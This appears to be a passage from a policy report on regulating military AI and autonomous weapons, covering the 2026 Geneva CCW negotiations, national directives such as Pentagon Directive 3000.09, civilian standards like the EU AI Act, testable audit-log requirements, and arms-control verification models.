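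The legal objection to traceability has some merit, since Liivoja found that existing law may not strictly require it. But states could have met this objection by writing "should" instead of presenting traceability as a legal duty, so it doesn't explain why they removed the word "traceability" altogether. The Pentagon has its own traceability principle, so the American government presumably sees some value in the idea. It may have feared that a UN text would let other governments help define what traceability requires.

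The deleted clause on reviewing targets is harder to assess. If a person reviewed every target before an attack, the weapon would not be selecting targets without human intervention, so it would not be autonomous. Read strictly, the clause would have banned most uses of the weapons that the rest of the text regulated. The United States and Russia had an obvious reason to resist that, and states that wanted only moderate rules might have hesitated too. Read more loosely, the clause would have required an officer to review the list of permitted target types before launch. That requirement would have been compatible with the rest of the text and could have survived as a compromise.

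By deleting the word, each government avoided making a promise but also lost one from the other side. American and Russian admirals would presumably each prefer the other's drones to be predictable. The loss was small, because neither side could have checked the other's promise and the text had no legal force. Still, if governments found the stability argument convincing, they should have fought hardest to keep the predictability requirement.

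### Most decision-support systems fall outside the text

The Geneva text covers only systems that select targets without human intervention. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that this excludes decision-support tools. Even a strong treaty based on the text would therefore largely not apply to Maven, Gospel and the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo.

The boundary also gives armies an incentive to add a nominal human veto. Suppose an army has a drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself. The army adds a screen on which an operator must press "approve" within ten seconds, and the operator approves everything. Because a person now intervenes before each attack, the army can argue that the drone is no longer an autonomous weapon and is exempt from the recommendations on testing and deactivation, which are intended to make human control real.

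The final definition may close part of this gap. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the law professor Aurel Sari, examines paragraph 25 of the adopted report. Earlier drafts described weapons and "functionally integrated" components, while the final version refers to weapons and technological components "operating together" that are capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

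Sari uses the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording. Under the looser new wording, a networked sensor that spots a vehicle, a separate program that classifies it and a drone that attacks it might all count as parts of one autonomous weapon, and the combination could change from one attack to the next. The text might therefore cover software that normally advises an analyst whenever its output goes straight to a weapon. The chair said that the new wording meant the same as the old, but Sari doubts this.

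The definition depends on what a system can do. The chair stated on the record that a system's purpose or primary function makes no difference, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on them. This could help decide whether the drone with the "approve" button counts as autonomous. If an operator can switch off the approval step by changing the settings, the drone can attack without it, and a strict reader would count it as autonomous. A government could object that the drone as fielded always waits for a person.

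Human Rights Watch says that the final version refers only to international humanitarian law, where earlier drafts referred to international law in general. This also limits how much the text could help prevent wars, because the most dangerous encounters for stability, such as two navies' drones shadowing each other in a disputed strait, happen in peacetime, when humanitarian law does not apply.

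### The November conference

The expert group passed its report to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from November 16. The report recommended that the conference endorse the set of elements and decide on further work, again by consensus. Many states wanted that work to be the negotiation of a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference then spent most of the week on a single sentence. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed its wording as it became weaker:

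| When | What the group would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
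| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The CCW's existing rules on particular weapons are set out in protocols, which bind the states that join them, while an "instrument" need not bind anyone. By the early hours of Saturday, supporters of a treaty had given up the word "protocol", and Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate". Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

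Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the conference ended just before five in the morning on November 21. States agreed "to elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, a legal news service, the expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether it should be legally binding.

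The change of verb may matter less than it seemed that night. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution setting up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention five years later. Losing the word "protocol" is more serious, because a mandate to write a protocol would have settled the legal form at the start. Now any party can reopen the question in 2028 and block a binding text after two years of drafting.

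### The reasons states gave

The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, which fits its statement in March that the proposed standards of human control went beyond existing law. It accepts some rules on autonomy, and its own military has had a directive on autonomous weapons for years, but it objects to other states having a say in those rules.

Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said Russia saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate added that the weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. If every state decides for itself, a rival will learn very little from the phrase "human control" about what a given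 weapon will do.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol and wanted negotiations to take no more than a year. They and other supporters argued that governments wrote the existing laws of war before machines could choose targets, and so did not design them for such decisions. Austria had warned in September that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disagreements.

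Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the outcome. Both reactions are defensible. The group has never before had a mandate to draft an instrument, but the new mandate leaves the most important question unanswered and keeps the consensus rule that prevented an answer this time.

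China was less prominent in the dispute. In September it welcomed the expert group's report and said it supported the "continuous development of rules" for emerging technologies, as long as the next mandate was acceptable to everyone. This left China uncommitted, and American and Russian opposition meant it did not have to say whether it would accept a binding text.

Support for a treaty has grown quickly, although the counts measure slightly different things. In September 2025, 42 states called the rolling text a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of starting negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the total during the November conference. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to" a binding instrument. Some of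 them may not have a vote in the CCW, and a state open to negotiations may still reject the resulting treaty.

The two sides argued mostly about whether the law has gaps and how to protect civilians. Austria mentioned peace and security, but the case for a treaty was not mainly about the danger of accidental war. Sharma and Vishnoi's advice to present regulation as a way to prevent miscalculation has therefore hardly been tried in Geneva. This argument might appeal to military officials who are unmoved by humanitarian ones. However, the CCW is a humanitarian treaty and its delegations include many lawyers who specialise in the law of war, so it may be the wrong place to make the argument.

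Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. They could, for example, build on the General Assembly's resolutions, which do not need consensus. Supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions also negotiated their treaties outside the CCW, in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan joined neither treaty.

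A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could include traceability, a strong human veto and a duty to disclose test methods, because no single government could remove them. But without the United States, Russia and China, it would not directly help prevent a miscalculation between them. It could still help two neighbours that both joined, if each had autonomous weapons and reason to fear the other's mistakes.

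## Political declarations, national directives and technical standards

Outside the Geneva talks, governments have signed political declarations on military AI and issued directives to their own armed forces. Governments and standards bodies have also written detailed technical rules for civilian AI. None of these documents gives one state a legal right to see another's records or test results, but they show how much governments will accept of audit trails, human veto authority and test transparency when they are not asked to sign a treaty.

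### Political commitments

The Political Declaration that the United States launched in 2023 covers all military AI, including the decision-support systems that mostly fall outside the Geneva text. Endorsing states should develop AI with methods, data sources and documentation that "their relevant defense personnel" can audit, which limits the audience to a state's own staff. The provision covers how engineers build a system, so a force could document every training image without recording what the model recommended on the day of a strike.

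The Declaration treats the human veto as a safeguard against malfunction, such as the ability to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. That would not help an officer whose system works as designed but proposes a strike based on an old photograph. The Declaration asks states to test their systems rigorously throughout their life, but not to share the results. The first version, from February 2023, also asked states to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that clause from the final version in November. China, Russia and India have not endorsed the Declaration.

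The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, began with broader support. Each produced a document without legal force:

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
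| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The Seoul document went further on traceability than the American Declaration by asking that people who use military AI be able to understand, explain and trace its outputs. It also called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons. The 2026 document affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and stressed testing, but it lost many supporters. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed it, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report published in Dawn. Later in February, RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 signatories and doubted whether there would be another summit.

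The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has an undated list of 45 endorsers, which includes Britain, France, Ukraine, Turkey and South Korea but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel. Pakistan endorsed it, but without India the declaration creates no shared commitment between the two neighbours whose missile incidents make the strongest case for such rules.

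At the summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing restraint whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both accepted it. This description fits a veto that slows a force down in combat, but it fits audit trails less well because a military that can trace its own mistakes benefits even if its rival keeps no logs.

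No single state can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on weapons are only recommendations. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted its third resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had supported a similar text a year earlier, which passed by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions. India opposed the first resolution in 2023. The resolutions urge states to keep talking and to move towards an instrument, but they contain no rules on logs, vetoes or disclosure.

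Another resolution, on military AI in general, passed in December 2024 by 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions. It affirms that international law applies at every stage of a system's life. States were much more divided over AI in nuclear command. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a text on its risks by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia voted against.

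In Lima in November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to affirm, since neither government wanted a machine to make that decision. The statement covers only the final decision, not the warning systems and advice that lead up to it.

The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert group that the Dutch government initiated, published its recommendations, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. The commission urges states to build legal and ethical requirements into military AI from the start and to leave decisions on nuclear use to humans. The recommendations cover far more of a system's life than the Lima statement does, but no government has to follow them.

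### Directive 3000.09

Governments are stricter when they write rules for their own forces. The best-known example is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), includes some provision on each measure except disclosure to other states.

The directive requires that "relevant personnel" be able to audit the technology and data behind a weapon, see how they work and explain them. It does not specify what a log must contain or how long it must be kept. Its closest provision to an audit trail requires the Pentagon's test office to set standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service.

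The rules on stopping a weapon are more concrete. Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. A weapon must complete its attacks within the period and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Within those limits, an autonomous weapon may attack without giving anyone a chance to object. The directive defines a class of "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it does not require every autonomous weapon to belong to it.

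The directive covers testing in the most detail. Forces must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for unanticipated behaviour, and check after each software change that critical safety features still work. These duties apply however the military buys the weapon. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, but it gives one official oversight of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It also states that reducing failures does not mean minimising risk by never attacking anything, which is reasonable for weapons but leaves the acceptable level of risk undefined.

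Three senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. A new algorithm or type of target can require another review if it takes the weapon outside what the officials approved. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against fast or massed attacks are exempt if they fire only at objects such as missiles and drones. A standard on human vetoes would need a similar exemption for missile defence. The deputy secretary can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

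The Pentagon's procedure for reviewing autonomous weapons is online, but outsiders know little about how it works in practice, and a foreign government can't find out whether a particular drone passed. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons after Directive 3000.09 was revised that year.

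The directive excludes cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon. It therefore mostly does not cover targeting software such as Maven or the chatbots that analysts use, even though they were involved in this year's most worrying incidents.

The directive's central phrase is also hard to apply. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites a 2016 American statement that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. In the article's example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, but it is unclear whether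 the drones may hunt for the scattered tanks one by one. If they may, they are choosing targets over an area that no officer has looked at since the launch.

### The revision of 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), aims to speed up the adoption of AI but also requires systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, which officials could later publish "where appropriate". Publishing these methods would be a step towards test transparency and would not reveal any test results.

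The 90 days ended on September 3. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive, although it could have issued one without announcing it. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide to American policy, though it may soon be superseded.

Critics fear that the update will weaken it. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would manage the risks if the new version compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued in March that a Pentagon memo from January had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate judgement. The memo may not have done so, because a memo about adopting AI faster can leave out a requirement without cancelling the directive that contains it.

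Congress may make some of the rules harder to remove by putting the review process into law, as would happen under the draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, give operators a way to intervene or terminate, and include fail-safes for manual control. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but would not forbid using it for nuclear targeting. The requirement for targeting records is closer to an audit trail than anything in the 2023 directive. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the committee evidently considered record-keeping compatible with adopting AI quickly.

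Applying the rules also takes staff. Pentagon officials have cut the independent test office, and the office in charge of responsible AI is short of people too. It had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a GAO audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

Suppliers can also restrict military use through their contract terms, but the Pentagon now wants them to accept "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

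### Britain, NATO, India and China

Britain's main rulebook is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable AI in Defence*, from November 2024. It applies to defence AI in general, so it covers the advisory software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Each defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for AI, assess the ethical risks of its projects and pass the riskiest ones up for approval. These duties create a record of who accepted a risk, which is useful after an accident, but not of what a system did. The wider British framework, as quoted by The Cove, promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase that lets whoever judges the context decide the amount of control.

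NATO's 2021 principles commit allies to AI that is traceable, reliable and "governable", which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. In 2023 a NATO review board began work on a certification standard that would turn the principles into concrete checks for industry and governments. The alliance's revised AI strategy of July 2024 added the aim of an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluation. Certification could matter more than the principles, because a ministry can refuse to buy a product that lacks a certificate. However, it would mostly reassure allies and is unlikely to reassure Russia.

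India's armed forces published their framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in October 2024. The Defence Research and Development Organisation, the government's military research agency, developed it around five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The framework is more practical than a declaration because it gives developers and evaluators criteria. Of the three proposed measures, it covers testing most fully and human veto authority least, since none of its five principles is human control. If India led the campaign for these measures, as Sharma and Vishnoi suggest, it could start by sharing its test criteria with Pakistan without revealing any results.

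China's public policy consists mainly of position papers. A 2021 paper on military AI calls for weapons to remain under human control and for people to be able to halt them at any time. As written, this is a stronger veto than the American one. But in a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed to ban only weapons that combine five features, one of which is that nobody can terminate them once they have started. The ban would therefore not cover a weapon with an off switch, even if its operators never had time to use it.

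Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that the Chinese representative at the 2026 summit in Spain spoke of maintaining "policy transparency". A government can be transparent about policy without publishing detailed internal rules like those in Directive 3000.09, and China has not published an equivalent. Chinese planners can therefore learn more about American safeguards than American planners can about Chinese ones.

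### How civilian standards make a rule testable

Most of these rules depend on words such as "appropriate", "rigorous" and "auditable", so two inspectors could examine the same drone and disagree about whether it complies. Engineers who write standards try to avoid such disagreements. Under the drafting rules of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a requirement written with "shall" must be verifiable. Instead of saying that a rope "shall be strong enough", for example, a standard could say that it "shall hold 500 kilograms for ten minutes without breaking", which anyone with a weight and a clock can check.

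A working group of experts writes the draft, and national standards bodies then comment and vote. An ISO draft can pass if two-thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. A single country therefore can't block a standard, though it can block a decision in Geneva. However, the standard is not binding by itself.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 shows how law and standards can work together. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as Maven or an autonomous military drone, but its rules for "high-risk" civilian systems are still a useful model.

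Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life. Companies must normally keep these logs for at least six months. For most systems, Article 12 describes only what the logs are for, such as spotting risks. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd with a watch list, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A military could easily adapt this list, because matching a vehicle with a target profile is similar to matching a face with a watch list.

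Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop with a button or similar control. For remote identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The article doesn't set a minimum time for this check or require information that the system did not use, so both people could confirm a false match by relying on the same bad photograph.

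The Act also requires companies to keep dated and signed test reports in their technical documentation, which regulators can demand. This is a form of test transparency between a company and a public authority, but defence ministries have no similar arrangement with each other.

These articles are too general for an engineer to test against, so the European Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies to supply the detail. A company that follows the resulting standards will be legally presumed to comply with the articles. ISO and the IEC, its partner for electrical standards, have been working on a standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, and on guidance for human oversight. Their existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, so following it can show that a company has a procedure for reviewing logs but not that a particular log is complete.

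IEEE, an engineers' association, took another approach in its standard 7001 on the transparency of autonomous systems. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. A buyer can demand a high level for investigators and a lower one for the public. This would suit military systems, since their owners will always disclose more to an internal investigator than to a foreign government.

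### Rewriting "auditable"

The 2023 directive already orders Pentagon officials to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for the department's ethical principles. The following example does this for the word "auditable" in a decision-support system that nominates targets. The first step is to decide what an auditor must be able to find out, which here is what the system showed the operator and what the operator then did. Each row of the table specifies a detail that "auditable" leaves open.

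| Open question | Requirement | Inspector's test |
|---|---|---|
| Which events? | The system shall record every nomination it displays and every approval, refusal and cancellation | Run an exercise with 300 nominations, film the screens and look for a matching record of each event |
| Which details? | Each record shall contain the software version, the input files or their hashes, the score and warnings as displayed, and the operator's identity | Choose 30 records at random, have an auditor who was absent reconstruct what the operator saw, and compare this with the film |
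| How exact? | Recorded times shall be within 0.1 seconds of a reference clock | Film the reference clock next to the screen |
| How safe from editing? | The system shall chain the records' hashes and send the latest code outside the unit every 60 seconds | Wait for a code to arrive, then alter one record in a copy of the log and delete one in another; the checking software must reject both copies |
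| How long? | The owner shall keep the records, input files and a working copy of the model for five years | Ask for the oldest record that should still exist and run the model on its inputs |
| What if recording fails? | The system shall warn the operator within five seconds and display no new nominations | Disconnect the log's storage during the exercise |

If the inspector finds a complete record for all 300 nominations, then by the rule of three there is 95% confidence that the system loses fewer than 1 in 100 records under similar conditions. A stricter limit would need a longer exercise, but software could generate thousands of nominations in a day. If any of the 300 records is missing, the system fails the test.

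Other people could reasonably choose different numbers. A navy might accept a code every hour, despite the greater risk of forgery, because its ships often keep radio silence. Applying the last row to an air defence system would be dangerous, because such a system should keep working when its log breaks. A standard would therefore need different versions for different kinds of system, and governments would argue over which version applied to which weapon.

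A system could also pass every test in the table while its operators approved each target in four seconds. The log would record these approvals but not prevent them, so the standard would need separate requirements for the veto. Some are easy to write, for example that an operator can cancel a strike order from any screen and that the cancellation reaches the launcher within two seconds. To test judgement, an inspector could hide 50 false target nominations among 1,000 in an exercise and require the reviewers to catch at least 40. This would measure whether people can catch errors in an exercise, but not whether they would dare to refuse a strike in a war.

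Precise standards may also lose political support. Governments can all endorse "auditable" because each can interpret the word to fit its own practice, and some would drop out if it were defined as 60 seconds and five years. But their withdrawal would reveal an existing disagreement. Engineers may also find it easier than diplomats to agree on such numbers. Allies could do this through NATO's standardisation agreements. The United States, Russia and China have no equivalent body for weapons, but all three take part in ISO's civilian work and could adopt a logging standard from it without negotiating one about weapons.

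### The instruments compared

A dash means that the instrument has no specific provision on the measure.

| Instrument | Legal force | Audit trail | Human veto | Test transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Political commitment | Design and documentation auditable by a state's own personnel | Ability to deactivate systems that misbehave | Testing, without disclosure |
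| REAIM documents, 2024 and 2026 | Political commitments | Users able to trace outputs (2024) | Human control of nuclear decisions (2024); human responsibility (2026) | Testing, without a duty to disclose results |
| General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI, 2023–2025 | Recommendations | – | – | – |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Political commitment | – | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
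| Global Commission, 2025 | Expert advice | Responsibility built in from the design stage | Human control of nuclear decisions | Testing, without a duty to disclose results |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Binds the Pentagon; officials can waive the senior review | Technologies and data sources auditable by relevant personnel | Deactivation procedures; "appropriate" judgement | Detailed testing duties, without disclosure to other states |
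| US Senate committee draft, June 2026 | Would bind the Pentagon if enacted | Records of targeting data and logic | Means to intervene or terminate | Test criteria and an internal incident repository |
| UK JSP 936, 2024 | Binds the defence ministry and forces | Documented risk decisions and named officers | "Appropriate" oversight | Internal assurance |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Political commitment among allies | Traceability, combined with explainability | Ability to disengage or deactivate | Testing and certification, mainly for allies |
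| India's evaluation framework, 2024 | Internal guidance | Transparency principle | Not among the five principles | Published evaluation framework |
| China's position papers, 2021 and 2022 | Statements of policy | – | People able to halt weapons at any time | – |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Binding law, with exclusively military systems excluded | Automatic logs for high-risk systems | Override and stop functions; two people confirm remote identification | Test reports available to regulators |
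| ISO/IEC and IEEE standards | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | Logging standard; levels of transparency for investigators | Guidance on oversight | Levels of transparency for certifiers |

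## Whether compliance can be checked

An inspector needs physical access to a targeting cell to film its screens and disconnect its log storage. An army can easily give its own inspectors this access, but it has good reason to deny it to a rival's. Without access, the rival has to trust a promise of complete logs or human approval. This could prevent an agreement altogether. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) observes that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether states can verify them.

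### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* uses this example to show that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards, but nobody has a comparable instrument for AI.

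Altmann notes that a remotely operated drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. Kallenborn writes that autonomy might be "just a setting". *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and then crashes into a target. It may switch between attacks that a human authorises and attacks that the AI carries out alone, and an inspector would see no difference between the two modes.

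Reading the code would not help inspectors much. Gubrud reports the common objection that even well-documented software is hard to interpret, and that a state could obscure or encrypt it. Software is also easy to copy. Building a new missile takes years and a visible factory, but an engineer can load a new model onto a thousand drones overnight, so drones that pass an inspection could be running different software the next day.

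Kallenborn points out that arms control has traditionally relied on monitoring production and purchases, because nuclear, chemical and biological weapons need special materials and skills. Simple autonomous weapons don't need these, and hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, since inspectors could look for bomb bays and gun mounts. But about 40 countries had armed drones by 2024, and Altmann does not expect those countries to give them up.

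A US government commission on AI concluded that arms control of AI weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended looking for ways to verify it. Altmann adds that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for rejecting agreements they disliked for other reasons.

### Enough disclosure, but not too much

Arms control agreements are rare, even though they could save both sides money spent on arms races. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a state could prove its honesty by letting the other side look wherever it liked, but that states refuse because inspectors would also see things that could help their own government in a war, such as a base's weak points. They therefore find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete.

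In one model of arms control, one state could arm in secret and the other could respond by arming or attacking. An agreement between them must meet two conditions. The transparency condition is that secret arming must be likely enough to be detected that the state is better off not trying it. The security condition is that inspectors must not learn so much that their government would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

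A simplified version shows how these conditions can conflict. Suppose a state gains *g* by cheating undetected and loses *c* if inspectors catch it, which happens with probability *t*. Cheating doesn't pay when *t* × *c* is at least (1 − *t*) × *g*, so:

*t* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *c*)

Suppose also that inspections reveal military secrets in proportion to how well they detect cheating. The inspecting state can then gain *a* × *t* by exploiting those secrets, but it would lose the agreement, which is worth *v* to it. It keeps the agreement when:

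*t* ≤ *v*/*a*

The numbers in this table are invented and serve only as illustrations.

| | Limit on large uncrewed warships | Ban on drone attacks without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from undetected cheating (*g*) | 20 | 60 |
| Loss if caught (*c*) | 60 | 40 |
| Lowest chance of detection that deters cheating | 25% | 60% |
| Advantage the inspecting state gets from complete access (*a*) | 50 | 100 |
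| Value of the agreement to the inspecting state (*v*) | 30 | 30 |
| Highest chance of detection the other state can safely allow | 60% | 30% |

Both sides can accept any warship inspections that catch between 25% and 60% of cheating. No level of drone inspection is acceptable to both, because inspections that catch 30% of cheating still leave it worthwhile, and those that catch 60% reveal too much.

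Negotiators could close the gap by raising the penalty for cheating from 40 to 140, which lowers the required detection rate to 30%. They could also design inspections that reveal half as much, which raises the safe limit to 60%. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, there would be no limit. Coe and Vaynman show that an agreement would then always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

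States don't need inspections if spies and satellites can detect enough cheating. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections, because shipyards took years to build a battleship and could hardly hide it. They could not agree on limits for aircraft and armies. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so limits would have required inspections, which Britain refused partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. Military AI is more like aircraft than battleships in this respect.

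The INF Treaty shows how better-designed inspections can save an agreement. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. It later proposed intrusive inspections at a single production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, after concluding that their military resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), pays more attention to domestic politics and, according to New Books Network's summary, argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

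In Iraq, the two conditions could not both be met. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and his personal security office. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 invasion. An innocent state that refuses to open its targeting logs could face the same suspicion.

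The model leaves out false alarms, although Coe and Vaynman note that frequent ones would make an agreement harder to sustain. False alarms matter for military AI because a jammed radio link can make a lawful attack look autonomous. A government also can't use the model to work out how much uncertainty to accept. In nuclear test ban talks in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) calls both numbers political judgements in *Proving the Negative*. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspections.

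### The model applied to the three measures

An audit-trail rule is workable if it is narrow. If forces only have to deposit hashes of their logs with an outside body, they reveal little besides the times of their attacks, and the body notices when no hashes arrive. Checking that the logs are complete requires much more access, because inspectors would have to compare them with missile stocks and visit control stations. Logs from decision-support systems are even more sensitive because they may contain intercepted communications or reports from spies, which no government would willingly show a rival.

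States would be strongly tempted to cheat on a human veto requirement and unlikely to be caught. Altmann notes that the delay caused by human control hardly matters against a much weaker enemy, but against an equal it can make a force lose its target or its own weapons. The temptation is therefore strongest between evenly matched rivals, where a miscalculation could do the most damage. Inspectors who watched the consoles closely enough to catch a violation would also learn about sensors and tactics.

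A test transparency standard requires disclosure, so a state that complies gives up information even if nobody verifies what it discloses. A rival can easily see whether a promised description of test methods has arrived, but it can't easily tell whether the description is true or whether the state has left out failed tests. The more detail a standard requires, the more of its weaknesses a state reveals and the more reason it has to distort the results.

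### What each method can prove

The sealed records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed would let inspectors check later whether a person ordered a particular attack. They can't show that a weapon is unable to attack autonomously, or reveal an attack that nobody logged. Even if every attack had an authentic record, random checks could miss rare violations. If 5% of attacks lacked human approval, inspectors who opened 60 records at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such attack. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, their chance would be only 6%. Random checks would expose a force that routinely skipped approval, but probably not one that skipped it in a single decisive battle. To detect that, a rival would need the right to demand the records of that battle.

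Hash functions and secure storage are in everyday use, but no state is known to have tried the complete scheme with a rival. Altmann suggests starting with simulations and moving on to hardware trials with governments. One model he mentions is the UK–Norway Initiative, in which the two countries rehearsed verifying the dismantling of a nuclear warhead.

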